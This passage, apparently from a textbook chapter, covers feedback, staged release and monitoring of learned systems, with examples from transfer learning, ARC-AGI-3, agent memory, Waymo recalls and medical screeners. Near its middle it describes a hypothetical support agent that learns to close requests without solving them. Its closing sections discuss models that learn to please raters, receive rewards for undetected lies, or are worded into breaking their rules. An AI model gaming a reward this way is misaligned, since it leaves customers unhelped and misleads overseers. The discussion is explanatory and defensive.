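target examples. Here d is the number of measurements that describe each case, and β is a number up to 1 that is higher when the chance of each answer changes more smoothly with those measurements. If β is 1, d is 2 and γ is 2, the exponent is (2 + 2)/(4 + 2), or 2/3. A million source examples are then worth 1,000,000^(2/3), or 10,000 target examples.

The public's first thousand grades are worth 100 specialist grades, or ten for one, but the rate gets worse as the collection grows. A million are worth 10,000, or 100 for one on average. To double that value, the team would need another 1.8 million grades from the public or 10,000 from specialists, so specialist grades are then the cheaper choice unless each costs more than about 180 times as much as one from the public. These figures are only a rough guide because the formula leaves out constant factors. The formula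 doesn't apply at all if the right answer has changed, as when an airline stops allowing a certain refund, because more of the old labels would only reinforce the old policy.

*On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020) measures how error in the source domain relates to error in the target domain, with both errors taken relative to the best candidate rule. Its transfer exponent, ρ, shows how low the source error must be to ensure a low target error. If ρ is 1, the two errors fall at the same rate. If ρ is 2, a source error of 1 in 10,000 still allows a target error of about 1 in 100.

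This measure depends on the direction of the transfer. Suppose few of the hospital's patients have borderline signs of disease but many of the clinic's do. The clinic's photographs then contain much more information about how to separate diseased patients from healthy ones than the hospital's, which contain little, and a system trained on the clinic's could do well at both places. The divergence in Ben-David and colleagues' ceiling is the same in both directions, so it doesn't reflect this difference.

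The divergence can also greatly overstate the error to expect in the target domain. In one of Hanneke and Kpotufe's examples, source cases are spread evenly between 0 and 2, target cases between 0 and 1, and the right cut-off in both domains is 0.5. Half of the source cases fall in the target's range, so each source case is worth about half a target case on average. With enough source cases the target error approaches zero, but a ceiling that adds the divergence to the source error never falls below a quarter.

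Hanneke and Kpotufe also proved that, for a given ρ, no method can guarantee that error falls faster than it would using only the more informative of the two datasets. This result again ignores constant factors, so combining the datasets may still be worthwhile in practice. It is also hard to know in advance which dataset is more informative.

Their later paper, *Help Me Help You* (2026), shows that the two datasets can be far more useful together when the source data contain a shortcut. In Colored MNIST, for example, colour predicts a digit's label correctly only 10% of the time in the reversed domain, while shape does so 75% of the time. With ten labelled digits from that domain, the chance that the colour rule scores at least as well as the shape rule is less than 1 in 1,000. Ten digits are far too few to learn shapes from, but they are enough to reject colour, and the learner can then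 learn shapes from thousands of source digits.

### Ways of using the feedback

Four methods differ in what they change and what they need.

| Method | What changes | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The model's parameters | Right answers for target cases |
| Adjusting without labels | An estimated rate, a threshold or the parameters | Unlabelled target cases and an assumption about the shift |
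| Reinforcement learning | The model's parameters | A score for each of the system's own attempts |
| Learning in context | The text or other input the model receives | Examples, results of earlier actions, or the model's own notes |

Retraining usually means fine-tuning, in which a model trained on source data continues training on target labels. *Help Me Help You* shows that fine-tuning can make the best possible use of the data, up to constant factors, when both domains share a best rule and the source data contain no shortcut of this kind. If either condition fails, the fine-tuned system can perform worse than one trained on the target labels alone. Pooling the source and target data can also be a poor choice when labels are noisy. Hanneke and Kpotufe give procedures that avoid these problems without prior knowledge of how the domains are related, but the procedures are mostly theoretical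 so far.

A model can be retrained separately for each task. In each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Test-time training briefly trains the model on a puzzle's example pairs before it answers. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, this method scored 53.5% on the private puzzles in a 2024 competition. The winner in 2020, which searched through combinations of hand-written operations, scored about 20%. Models and budgets also changed in those four years, so test-time training may not account for the whole difference.

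Without labels, a team can still adjust a system if it knows what kind of shift has occurred. If only prevalence differs at the community clinic, the share of patients with an alarm is 0.90r + 0.05(1 − r), where r is the rate of disease. The screener raises 67 alarms per 1,000 patients, so the estimate of r is 2%, and the clinic can use it to recalculate the probability of disease after an alarm. With only 1,000 patients, chance could put the estimate between about 0.2% and 3.8%. With 10,000, the range would be about 1.4% to 2.6%.

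Training a system on its own most confident answers also needs no labels, but it can reinforce its errors. If the invoice program is 99.5% confident that a new supplier's order number is the total, training on that answer will make the mistake harder to correct.

### A robot that learns from its own attempts

Reinforcement learning can use failed attempts as well as successful ones. Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0.5, applied it to a later robot model in *π∗0.6* (2025), using a five-step method called RECAP.

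1. The robot attempts a task, and people sometimes take over to correct it.
2. A second network learns from the recorded attempts to predict how well an attempt will turn out from any given moment.
3. Each action gets the label "good" if it improved the prospects by more than a set margin, and "bad" otherwise. If the chance of success is 60% before the robot grasps a cup and 40% afterwards, the grasp is bad.
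4. The robot's model trains on all the actions together with their labels, so it learns to produce either kind on request.
5. In use, the model always receives the label "good".

Ordinary imitation would copy the clumsy grasp along with the successful ones. *ExToken* (2026) explains that the labels let RECAP learn from mediocre attempts without the more complicated updates that reinforcement learning often requires. The company reported that on some of its hardest tasks, the method more than doubled the number completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. These gains came from practice on the same tasks, so they show what feedback can do after a robot reaches a new setting, not how well it will perform on arrival.

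Researchers are also trying to adapt robots without retraining them. *VLRLA* (2026) proposes in-context reinforcement learning, in which the model's input includes a record of earlier attempts.

### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can learn while it acts. It consists of 135 small games, 25 of them public. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action, such as pressing a key, clicking a cell or undoing a move. The games have no instructions, so the player has to discover what the actions do and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and later levels require the player to combine what it learned in earlier ones.

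To score each level, the benchmark divides the number of actions a typical successful human player needed by the number the system took, and squares the result. If the player needed 10 actions, a system that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. The benchmark therefore rewards systems that learn from few trials.

The Foundation states that people can solve 100% of the games. This means that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game finished it, not that a typical person finishes them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

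In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of any leading model on ARC-AGI-3, at 0.5%. By late July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness, also called a scaffold, can control what the model remembers and how often it runs, as *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) describes.

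The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and between actions it keeps only what the model writes in its notes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning, and it summarises long histories instead of cutting them off. OpenAI designed these features for its own models.

OpenAI had tested this difference in July. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after every action and had to work out the game again from its brief notes. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, it also lost its oldest moves. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and summarised the history, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI changed both settings together, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

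For GPT-6 Astra, memory mattered more than additional reasoning. A model that repeatedly has to rediscover the rules uses more actions and costs more to run. With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with reasoning effort set to none, compared with 62.7% at maximum effort with the Standard harness. At maximum effort, the run with the Provider Adapter also cost less than the one with the Standard harness, about $17,000 against $26,000.

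Both scores are correct, but they measure different things. The Standard harness is better for comparing models, and on it the score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared 7.8% with 99.9% and so mixed results from different harnesses. The 99.9% figure is more relevant to a team whose product would preserve the model's reasoning.

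A harness can also supply knowledge that the model lacks. Before the launch, the Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around a few public games and then tested them on the rest. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The official scores therefore exclude results from harnesses designed for the benchmark.

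Part of the difficulty may come from the visual format. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote the logic of five public games as short strings of text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on the benchmark's semi-private games, cleared every level. But some of the puzzles were inherently spatial, so the text versions were not exact copies, which may also have made them easier.

Even so, GPT-6 Astra's result is strong evidence that a model can learn quickly in small unfamiliar worlds. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. It invented a shorthand for the state of each game. In a separate test with a programming tool, it wrote programs to plan its moves.

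ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world. The games also give unusually good feedback. Unlike in a clinic or an accounts office, the result of every action is visible immediately, and most mistakes add only a few extra moves.

### Carrying lessons from one task to the next

An agent in an office has to carry what it learns from one task to the next. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Connect the Dots*, trained language models to do this. In one type of environment, an agent crosses a grid with holes in it, using four actions, A, B, C and D. Each action moves it in a different direction, but which action goes with which direction changes between environments, and the agent isn't told. After each task, the agent writes a note that it receives at the start of the next task in the same environment.

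The researchers used reinforcement learning on sequences of four tasks. They credited each step for results on the current task and later ones, so training favoured exploration and notes that helped later. The table shows success rates for Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model.

| | First task | Fourth task |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18% | 28% |
| After training | 45% | 76% |

The gain between the first and fourth tasks grew from 10 points to 31. Success on the first task can't rise much further, because an agent that starts with holes on three sides has a 75% chance of falling into one on its first move.

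The same training also improved performance in two environments that the model hadn't practised in. But in one of them, which simulates a computer terminal, the model did no better on later tasks than on earlier ones, because the tasks were not closely related and there was little to carry over. Chen and colleagues suggest that the training helped there instead by making the model better at using information within a single task.

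In one problem from a larger experiment, the agent had to infer the equation that governed a simulated system without being shown the right answer. It could take more measurements in each task. Its score measured how close its equation was to the true one, but it never saw this score. After training, it still did better on later tasks, because it could learn from the accumulated measurements. The trained 27-billion-parameter model roughly matched Qwen3.8-Max, a leading model from the same developer, on this problem and two others. The researchers limited Qwen3.8-Max to low reasoning effort, so it might have done better with more.

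Notes can also hurt performance. In an environment where agents had to find low-penalty paths across a grid, the 27-billion-parameter model did worse before training with its own notes and a partial map than with neither. A team that adds a memory to an existing agent should therefore compare results with and without it. All of these environments were simulations, and the longest test sequences had eight tasks.

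### Stored routines

An agent can also store a whole procedure instead of a note. *PreAct* (Li, 2026) describes an agent that operates phone apps, desktop programs and websites. When the agent succeeds at a task, such as adding a contact, the system turns the recorded run into a small program that can repeat the steps with a different name and number. Before each step, the program checks that the screen looks as expected. If it doesn't, the agent takes over. Successful replays on the desktop and the web were 8.5 to 13 times as fast as solving the task again, and needed no language model for the individual steps.

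A stored routine can run to its last step without completing its task. For example, one routine filled in the contact form and pressed "Save", but no contact appeared. PreAct therefore resets the environment, runs each new routine once, and keeps it only if the benchmark's checker confirms the result. Li measured how the number of solved tasks changed from the first round to a second round of the same tasks.

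| Benchmark | Tasks | Change with the check | Change without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone) | 15 | +1.2 | −1.4 |
| OSWorld (desktop) | 6 | +0.2 | −2.4 |
| WebArena (website) | 12 | −4.0 | −5.75 |

The check helped on all three benchmarks, but results on WebArena still got much worse. The check rejected about 83% of the routines there, and the first version of PreAct did not return to the ordinary agent when it had no routine. After Li added this fallback, the loss shrank from 4 tasks to 1.

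The agent seemed to do worse on unseen desktop tasks when it had routines stored from six others. In three runs on 30 unseen tasks, it solved 21, 15 and 14, an average of 55.6%. Without stored routines it solved about 20, or 67%, but Li ran that comparison only once. The drop may be due to chance, because it averaged about three tasks while the three runs varied by up to seven, and the best of them beat the run without routines. But PreAct also sometimes chose a routine for the wrong program because the task descriptions shared words such as "open" and "message", and the agent then wasted steps on it, which could plausibly explain the drop.

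The check is also harder to use outside a benchmark. Running a routine again to verify it is harmless if the environment can be reset, but rerunning a payment routine would pay the bill twice. Li suggests inspecting the final state without changing it, or testing the routine in an isolated copy of the environment.

### What spoils feedback

Feedback often arrives late. Suppose the managers enter their answer for each invoice only after the program has handled another 99. The program can then repeat one misunderstanding on 100 invoices before the first correction arrives, and the halving algorithm's limit rises from 10 mistakes to 1,000. The delay can be much longer in medicine. At the hospital's new branch, the screener's misses became known only after two years, and by then the clinic might have a different camera.

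Some outcomes are never observed. For example, a bank doesn't find out whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid the loan. Similarly, the managers may see only the invoices that the program sends them to sign. If the program wrongly lets an invoice through, nobody corrects it, and it can repeat the mistake indefinitely. The program can avoid this by requiring a signature whenever any remaining candidate would require one. Every mistake is then a needless signature, which a manager will notice, but each mistake may eliminate only one candidate, so the limit rises from 10 mistakes to 1,023.

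Missing outcomes can also make a worse system look better. Of every 1,000 patients at the branch, the screener raises an alarm for 135, who see a specialist, and the specialist confirms the disease in 90. The screener misses another ten patients who have the disease. Suppose the developers retrain it on the specialist's findings, and the new version raises only 100 alarms, of which 80 are correct. The share of correct alarms has risen from 67% to 80%, but the number of missed patients has doubled to 20, and none of them appear in the specialist's records.

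The branch could examine a random tenth of the patients without an alarm and count each miss it finds as ten misses. With the original version, this would require about 87 extra examinations per 1,000 patients and find one miss on average. The branch would therefore need to screen about 10,000 patients to find ten misses.

When an outcome is slow to arrive or missing, developers often use a proxy, a measure that is easier to collect. A proxy that works well at first can fail once a system learns from it. Suppose a customer service agent gets a reward whenever a customer's request is marked as closed. When it tries to solve the problem, it succeeds and closes the request 60% of the time. When it just sends a standard reply and closes the request, the problem isn't solved, but the request stays closed 95% of the time because few customers complain. Reinforcement learning will favour the standard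 reply. The share of requests that earn a reward then rises from 60% to 95%, while the share of problems solved falls from 60% to zero.

The company could ask a random sample of customers whether the agent solved their problem. It should keep some of those answers out of the reward. An agent trained on all of them might learn to please customers without helping them, and the company would have no independent way to detect this.

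## Releasing in stages and watching for failure

Some feedback comes only from use, and the people who provide it are harmed by the system's early mistakes. A staged release limits that harm. The team puts the system into use in steps, each larger or riskier than the last, and checks the results before taking the next one. It usually starts by running the system silently alongside current practice. The system then advises a person who makes every decision, later decides a small share of cases alone, and finally goes into wide use.

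### Four stages for the screener

Suppose the community clinic photographs 500 patients a week and a specialist grades every photograph. About ten of those patients have the disease. The clinic wants the specialist to look only at patients the screener flags, and the screener to clear the rest. The team expects the screener to miss 10% of sick patients, as it did at the hospital, and wants to know quickly if the true figure is 20%.

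| Stage | Who decides | What it can reveal | Length | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | The specialist, without seeing the screener's answer | Misses and false alarms among local patients | 78 sick patients, about 8 weeks | 13 misses occur |
| With approval | The specialist, after seeing the answer | Whether she defers to the screener | 1,000 patients, 2 weeks | She overrules it 35 times or fewer |
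| Small share | The screener, for a random 10% of patients | Whether patients with an alarm reach treatment | 8 weeks, about 27 alarms | A patient with an alarm gets no appointment |
| Wide use | The screener, for everyone | Rare faults and changes over time | First check after 5,000 patients, 10 weeks | 16 misses occur before the first check |

The silent stage lasts until the specialist has found 78 sick patients, which should take about 3,900 patients. The team stops the trial if the screener misses 13 or more of the 78. There is a 4.5% chance that the team will stop needlessly if the screener misses 10% of sick patients, and an 81% chance that it will stop if the screener misses 20%. The count of misses cannot fall, so the team can stop at the thirteenth without changing these chances. Passing is weaker evidence than stopping, because a screener that misses 15% would still pass about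 60% of the time. The count also omits sick patients whom both the screener and the specialist miss, so the team should give some patients a full examination.

The silent stage can't show how the screener's answers influence the specialist. If the screener performs as expected, her independent grades will differ from its answers for about 51 patients per 1,000 (49 false alarms and 2 misses). Once she can see the answers, she should still overrule about that many. Chance alone would reduce the number to 35 or fewer only about 1% of the time. A fall in overrulings could mean that she has started to trust the screener too much, or that it is drawing her attention to signs she used to overlook. A second specialist can find out which by grading the same photographs without seeing the screener's answers.

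In the third stage, the screener decides for 50 patients a week, of whom about one is sick, so it would take a year and a half to see 78 sick patients. Limiting the screener to a small share of patients therefore reduces the harm from a high miss rate, but it also makes the miss rate hard to measure. The team can keep measuring it by running the screener silently on the other 90% of patients. The specialist can also grade the photographs from the small share each evening, so that the clinic can call back anyone the screener missed.

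Once the system is in wide use, the specialist continues to grade every photograph that does not trigger an alarm for the first 5,000 patients. The team expects about 10 misses, or 20 if the miss rate has doubled. Stopping at 16 misses gives a 5% chance of stopping needlessly and an 84% chance of detecting a doubled miss rate. Grading a random tenth of these photographs from the start would take 50,000 patients, or almost two years, to provide the same evidence. Both plans require about 4,700 gradings, so it makes sense to do most of them early and reduce the share later.

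Stopping means returning to an earlier stage, so the clinic must keep enough specialist time free to go back. It should also write the rules for stopping before each stage begins, because a team that has already seen 13 misses may find reasons to excuse one of them.

### Two medical systems that met new conditions

A widely used sepsis predictor shows why each hospital needs its own silent stage. Epic, a large American supplier of medical records software, built the model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported that the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 76% to 83% of the time. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an outside test on 38,455 hospital stays and found a figure of 63%. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis. It still raised alerts for 18% of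 all patients, and only about 12% of those alerts were right.

In 2022 Epic revised the model and began recommending that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it. Later research at Michigan found that the older model did little better than chance on predictions made before doctors had ordered a blood culture, a common test for infection. Some of its apparent skill may have come from signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. A silent test should therefore count only warnings that arrive early enough to change treatment.

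Google's eye-disease screener had different problems in Thailand. Emma Beede and colleagues at Google studied its use in 11 clinics and reported in 2020 that it had rejected about 21% of the first 1,838 photographs as too poor to grade. Many clinics couldn't darken the room to help patients' pupils open wide enough for a clear picture. Nurses had to retake photographs or refer patients to a specialist elsewhere, sometimes when the nurses could see nothing wrong. Slow internet connections also lengthened the queues. An accuracy test that used only gradable photographs would not have revealed these problems.

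A later Thai trial, published in 2022, tested the system on 7,651 patients at nine sites. The system detected 91.4% of patients with sight-threatening disease, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who reviewed the photographs, and the two had nearly the same specificity. The specialists' review also served as a safeguard during the trial, much like the approval stage at the community clinic. The two studies are compatible because a system can grade photographs well and still be hard to use where good photographs are difficult to take.

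### Driverless taxis in new cities

Alphabet's driverless taxi company, Waymo, has expanded city by city. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) report in *Rise of the machines* that its cars drove 70,000 miles in San Francisco without a human driver in 2022 and 13.5 million in 2024. At the human crash rate that Waymo now uses for the city, people would average about half an injury crash in 70,000 miles. The first year could therefore reveal common faults, but it included too few miles to show whether the cars were safer than people.

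By the end of June 2026, Waymo had recorded 271.3 million driverless miles in five areas. The table gives its figures for crashes with any injury per million miles.

| Area | Driverless miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
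| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo's rate varies much less between areas than the human benchmark does. The large reduction in San Francisco therefore comes mostly from the city's high benchmark, so the percentage reductions are a poor guide to where the cars drive best.

The benchmark comes from police records of crashes in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. It also raises the human rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%, so most of the difference would remain. Waymo can't adjust for time of day, because the mileage data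 for human drivers are annual averages.

Waymo reports a 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes, with about 3 where the human benchmark predicts 58. The figures for individual cities are less certain. Atlanta has a 100% reduction, but human drivers would be expected to have only 1.9 such crashes over the same distance, and a fleet no safer than them would have a 15% chance of having none. Each new city has too few miles to measure serious injuries well, which is the same problem that makes deaths hard to measure.

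Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) independently compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers, using data up to the end of 2024. Until June 2025, companies had to report even tiny collisions involving automated cars, whereas people seldom call the police about a scratch. The researchers therefore read each collision report and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash. They found 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, a rate 68% below the human one. The judgement is subjective, but they counted cases marked "maybe" against Waymo.

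In Austin, where the service was new, Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than the human rate of 3.5 per million miles. Waymo's rate is based on two crashes, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 13 per million miles. Teoh and colleagues caution that their overall result may not apply to future locations or to other companies' cars.

Some critics object to comparing Waymo's cars with the average human-driven car. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports their argument that Waymo's cars are new and full of sensors, while the average car may be old, so the comparison mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, which is reasonable but leaves open whether a sober driver in a new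 car would do as well. Teoh and colleagues add that Waymo's cars often travel with nobody inside to injure, which is one reason for their low rate of injury crashes.

Infobae also reports a different criticism from Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, who argues that combined safety figures can serve as publicity and draw attention away from unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. Such figures can hide faults like Waymo's trouble with school buses.

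### Faults that appeared in service

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is extended. In late 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such a bus and then drove on while children might still have been crossing. Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

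The cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how they predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software in a car waiting for a school bus sometimes classified the car as blocking the bus, and the car drove past. Each part might have seemed harmless alone, and the old feature had not caused this behaviour before the release.

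The filing gives the main dates.

1. In mid-September 2025, Waymo deployed the release broadly.
2. On 22 September, its monitoring recorded the first known event.
3. In October, its engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause.
4. On 30 October, a safety committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next regular release.
5. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed the correction in steps on all 3,067 affected vehicles.

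The correction was complete eight weeks after the first known event. Waymo reported no collisions from the fault, so it did not appear in the crash figures. Waymo found it by counting a specific kind of event. Media reports prompted NHTSA to open its own investigation on 17 October, according to the agency's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

The fault may have been too rare to show up in a small release stage. In January 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer said that its cars met thousands of school buses a week (CBS News, *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). Waymo linked the fault to 12 citations over about seven weeks. If the cars met 2,000 buses a week, that is fewer than one citation per 1,000 encounters, although some violations probably went uncited. At that rate, by the rule of three, a test would need more than 3,000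 encounters to have a 95% chance of including at least one such case. A team with a list of rare but serious situations could simulate them before each release.

The correction did not end the violations. The Austin school district counted its twentieth incident of the school year by 1 December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). The district had asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when children board and leave buses, and told CBS News that the company refused. A stopping rule would have suited those hours, because a pause would have removed most of the risk while suspending service for a few hours a day.

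At least one later violation had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this account as a preliminary finding. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus. A test of the software alone would not have measured the risk of an assistant giving a wrong answer.

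In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had been adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under examination occurred after the correction. Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The lack of citations is encouraging, but that period included the summer holiday, when few school buses run.

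Other faults appeared as the cars encountered new roads and weather. In May 2026, Waymo recalled its software because cars on faster roads might slow for a flooded lane without stopping (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). In June, it issued a second recall because cars might enter closed construction zones on freeways. In its recall notice, NHTSA (2026) listed 3,871 vehicles and described the permanent remedy as still under development.

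The news article *Data* (2026) reports that Waymo paused its freeway service in May because of construction zones. In effect, this returned freeways to an earlier stage of release while the service continued elsewhere. The low crash rates on city streets were no reason to delay the pause, because the human benchmark excludes freeways.

### Monitoring after release

A team can monitor a system's inputs, its outputs, or the outcomes for the people it serves. Inputs take the least work to monitor, because nobody has to establish the right answers. The screener's team could repeat its earlier classifier test each month, comparing the latest photographs with those from the silent stage, and treat a clear difference as a warning.

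Such an alarm is not enough to show that errors have risen. If a new camera prints the date in a corner, the classifier will separate the months almost perfectly, while the screener may ignore the date and perform as before. Large samples also make small changes detectable. With 50,000 photographs a month, a rise in dark pictures from 10.0% to 10.5% is statistically clear but may hardly matter. A team that tracks 20 independent measurements, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm at each check.

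Error can also rise when inputs stay the same. Waymo's August release changed the software, but the school buses in Austin looked the same as before, so an input monitor would have detected nothing. Error at the eye clinic could also rise without any change in the photographs if specialists revised their definition of disease. A team can partly guard against faulty updates by running every new version on a fixed set of difficult cases, but this won't help if the right answers have changed.

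A screener's outputs may also barely change when it starts missing many more sick patients. At the clinic, it should raise about 67 alarms per 1,000 patients. If a dirty lens reduces its sensitivity from 90% to 60%, it misses four times as many sick patients, but alarms fall only to 61 per 1,000 because so few patients are sick. The team would need about 10,000 patients, or 20 weeks, to detect this drop reliably. If the dirt also causes six extra false alarms per 1,000, the total does not change.

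Only outcomes measure error directly, and when errors are rare, the team has to check many cases to find a few. The specialist can find more misses in the same time if the team chooses some of the cases she grades. Suppose the silent stage showed that 60% of misses were among the tenth of photographs that came closest to raising an alarm. Grading all of that tenth would find about 1.2 misses per 1,000 patients, six times as many as grading a random tenth. But after a shift, the screener can miss cases that come nowhere near raising an alarm, so the specialist should also grade some photographs chosen at random.

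Input alarms are still useful for deciding when to check the screener more closely. After an alarm, the clinic could have the specialist grade every photograph for two weeks. That would cover about 20 sick patients, too few to detect a doubled miss rate reliably but enough to notice a much larger drop in sensitivity. If sensitivity has fallen to 60%, the screener will miss about eight of the 20 instead of two.

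### Rules for updates and monitoring

Regulators approve a particular version of a learned medical device, but retraining creates a new one. The US Food and Drug Administration lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, their benefits and risks, and how it will test each one. After the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, the screener's maker might plan to retrain it for new cameras and release each version only if it misses no more than a stated share of sick patients in a fresh test. Using the screener for a second disease would normally fall outside such a plan.

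The European Union's AI Act sets broader duties for systems it classes as high-risk, though lawmakers have postponed these duties. Once they apply, a provider will have to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on how its system performs throughout its life. It will also have to report serious incidents to the authorities, in most cases within 15 days of learning about them. Organisations that use such a system will have to monitor it and inform the provider of risks, so a clinic would share responsibility for noticing that a screener had begun to miss patients.

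Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated cars, but not the miles those cars drive. Teoh and colleagues could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, because it publishes its mileage voluntarily. They also had to reduce 1,692 overlapping records to 977 separate incidents and read the accounts by hand, a method they consider unsustainable as fleets grow. They recommend requiring companies to report mileage by month and location, which would let outsiders follow crash rates in each new city from its first weeks. Better crash reports would still omit the school-bus violations, since none of those in Waymo's recall filing involved a collision. A regulator that wants early warning of such faults would also need reports of serious traffic violations.

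## Deciding when a failure could not be undone

A failure is irreversible if nobody can correct the system and try again afterwards. Waymo, by contrast, could correct its cars after they passed stopped school buses, and the community clinic could return to having a specialist grade every photograph. A failure can be reversible in this sense even if it causes permanent harm. A patient whose disease the screener misses may lose her sight for good, but the clinic can still repair the screener before the next patient arrives. If an agent deletes a company's accounts and every backup, and the company closes, the company can never run a corrected version of the agent.

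### When retraining is enough

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, describes situations in which failures can be corrected in *Low stakes alignment* (2021). Alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only the system's average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. If distribution shift occurs in such a situation, the system does badly on the new cases until its developers retrain it on them, and the total loss stays small.

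Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, k the number of decisions the system makes before a correction takes effect, and T the total number of decisions. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that behaves as intended, within a constant multiple of

ρ × k × √T

The average loss per decision is then at most about ρk/√T, which shrinks as the system makes more decisions. Suppose a wrong invoice costs at most $100 and a correction takes effect after 100 invoices. Ignoring the constant factor, the bound on the average loss is $10 per invoice after a million invoices and $1 after 100 million. If one decision could cost $10 million, with the same delay, the system would have to make a billion billion decisions to bring the bound down to $1.

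This limit depends on correct feedback, as does the limit on the halving algorithm's mistakes. Christiano accepts that the standard proof doesn't cover neural networks, though he expects a similar result to hold for them.

The product ρk, the damage a system can do before anyone corrects it, is useful without the rest of the formula. Suppose the invoice company lets an agent make payments of up to $50,000, and staff review them once a week, after 1,000 payments. The agent could lose $50 million before the review. With a cap of $1,000 and a review every day, after 200 payments, it could lose $200,000. The agent is no more accurate, but the company would survive the largest possible loss. The bank should enforce the cap so that the agent can't change it.

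Small decisions can add up to a disaster if nobody understands them. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. AI systems could still make that world much worse through a series of small changes that people can't understand.

John Wentworth lists other ways trial and error can fail in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). In one example, a software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers make the software fail silently, so customers have as many problems as before but the executive no longer sees them. Wentworth thinks training a model on human ratings has the same effect, because it favours whatever mistakes the raters overlook.

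People may also fail to ask the right question. Wentworth imagines someone who asks an AI system for a cheap fusion generator, finds that it works, and publishes the plans without asking whether the generator could easily be turned into a bomb. Leaded petrol passed its early tests because its harm took decades of widespread use to appear. In Christiano's terms, k can be enormous even when each decision does almost no harm.

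### From safe cases to dangerous ones

When a failure could not be undone, developers cannot rely on retraining the system afterwards. Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes" and lists five difficulties that make it harder with advanced AI than in an ordinary first attempt.

1. Developers may misjudge behaviour even in safe tests, for instance because the work is too complicated to follow. They may then reward lies or cheating that they have failed to detect.
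2. They may recognise bad behaviour without being able to train it away. People can still word requests so that current models break their rules, although the models are capable of following them.
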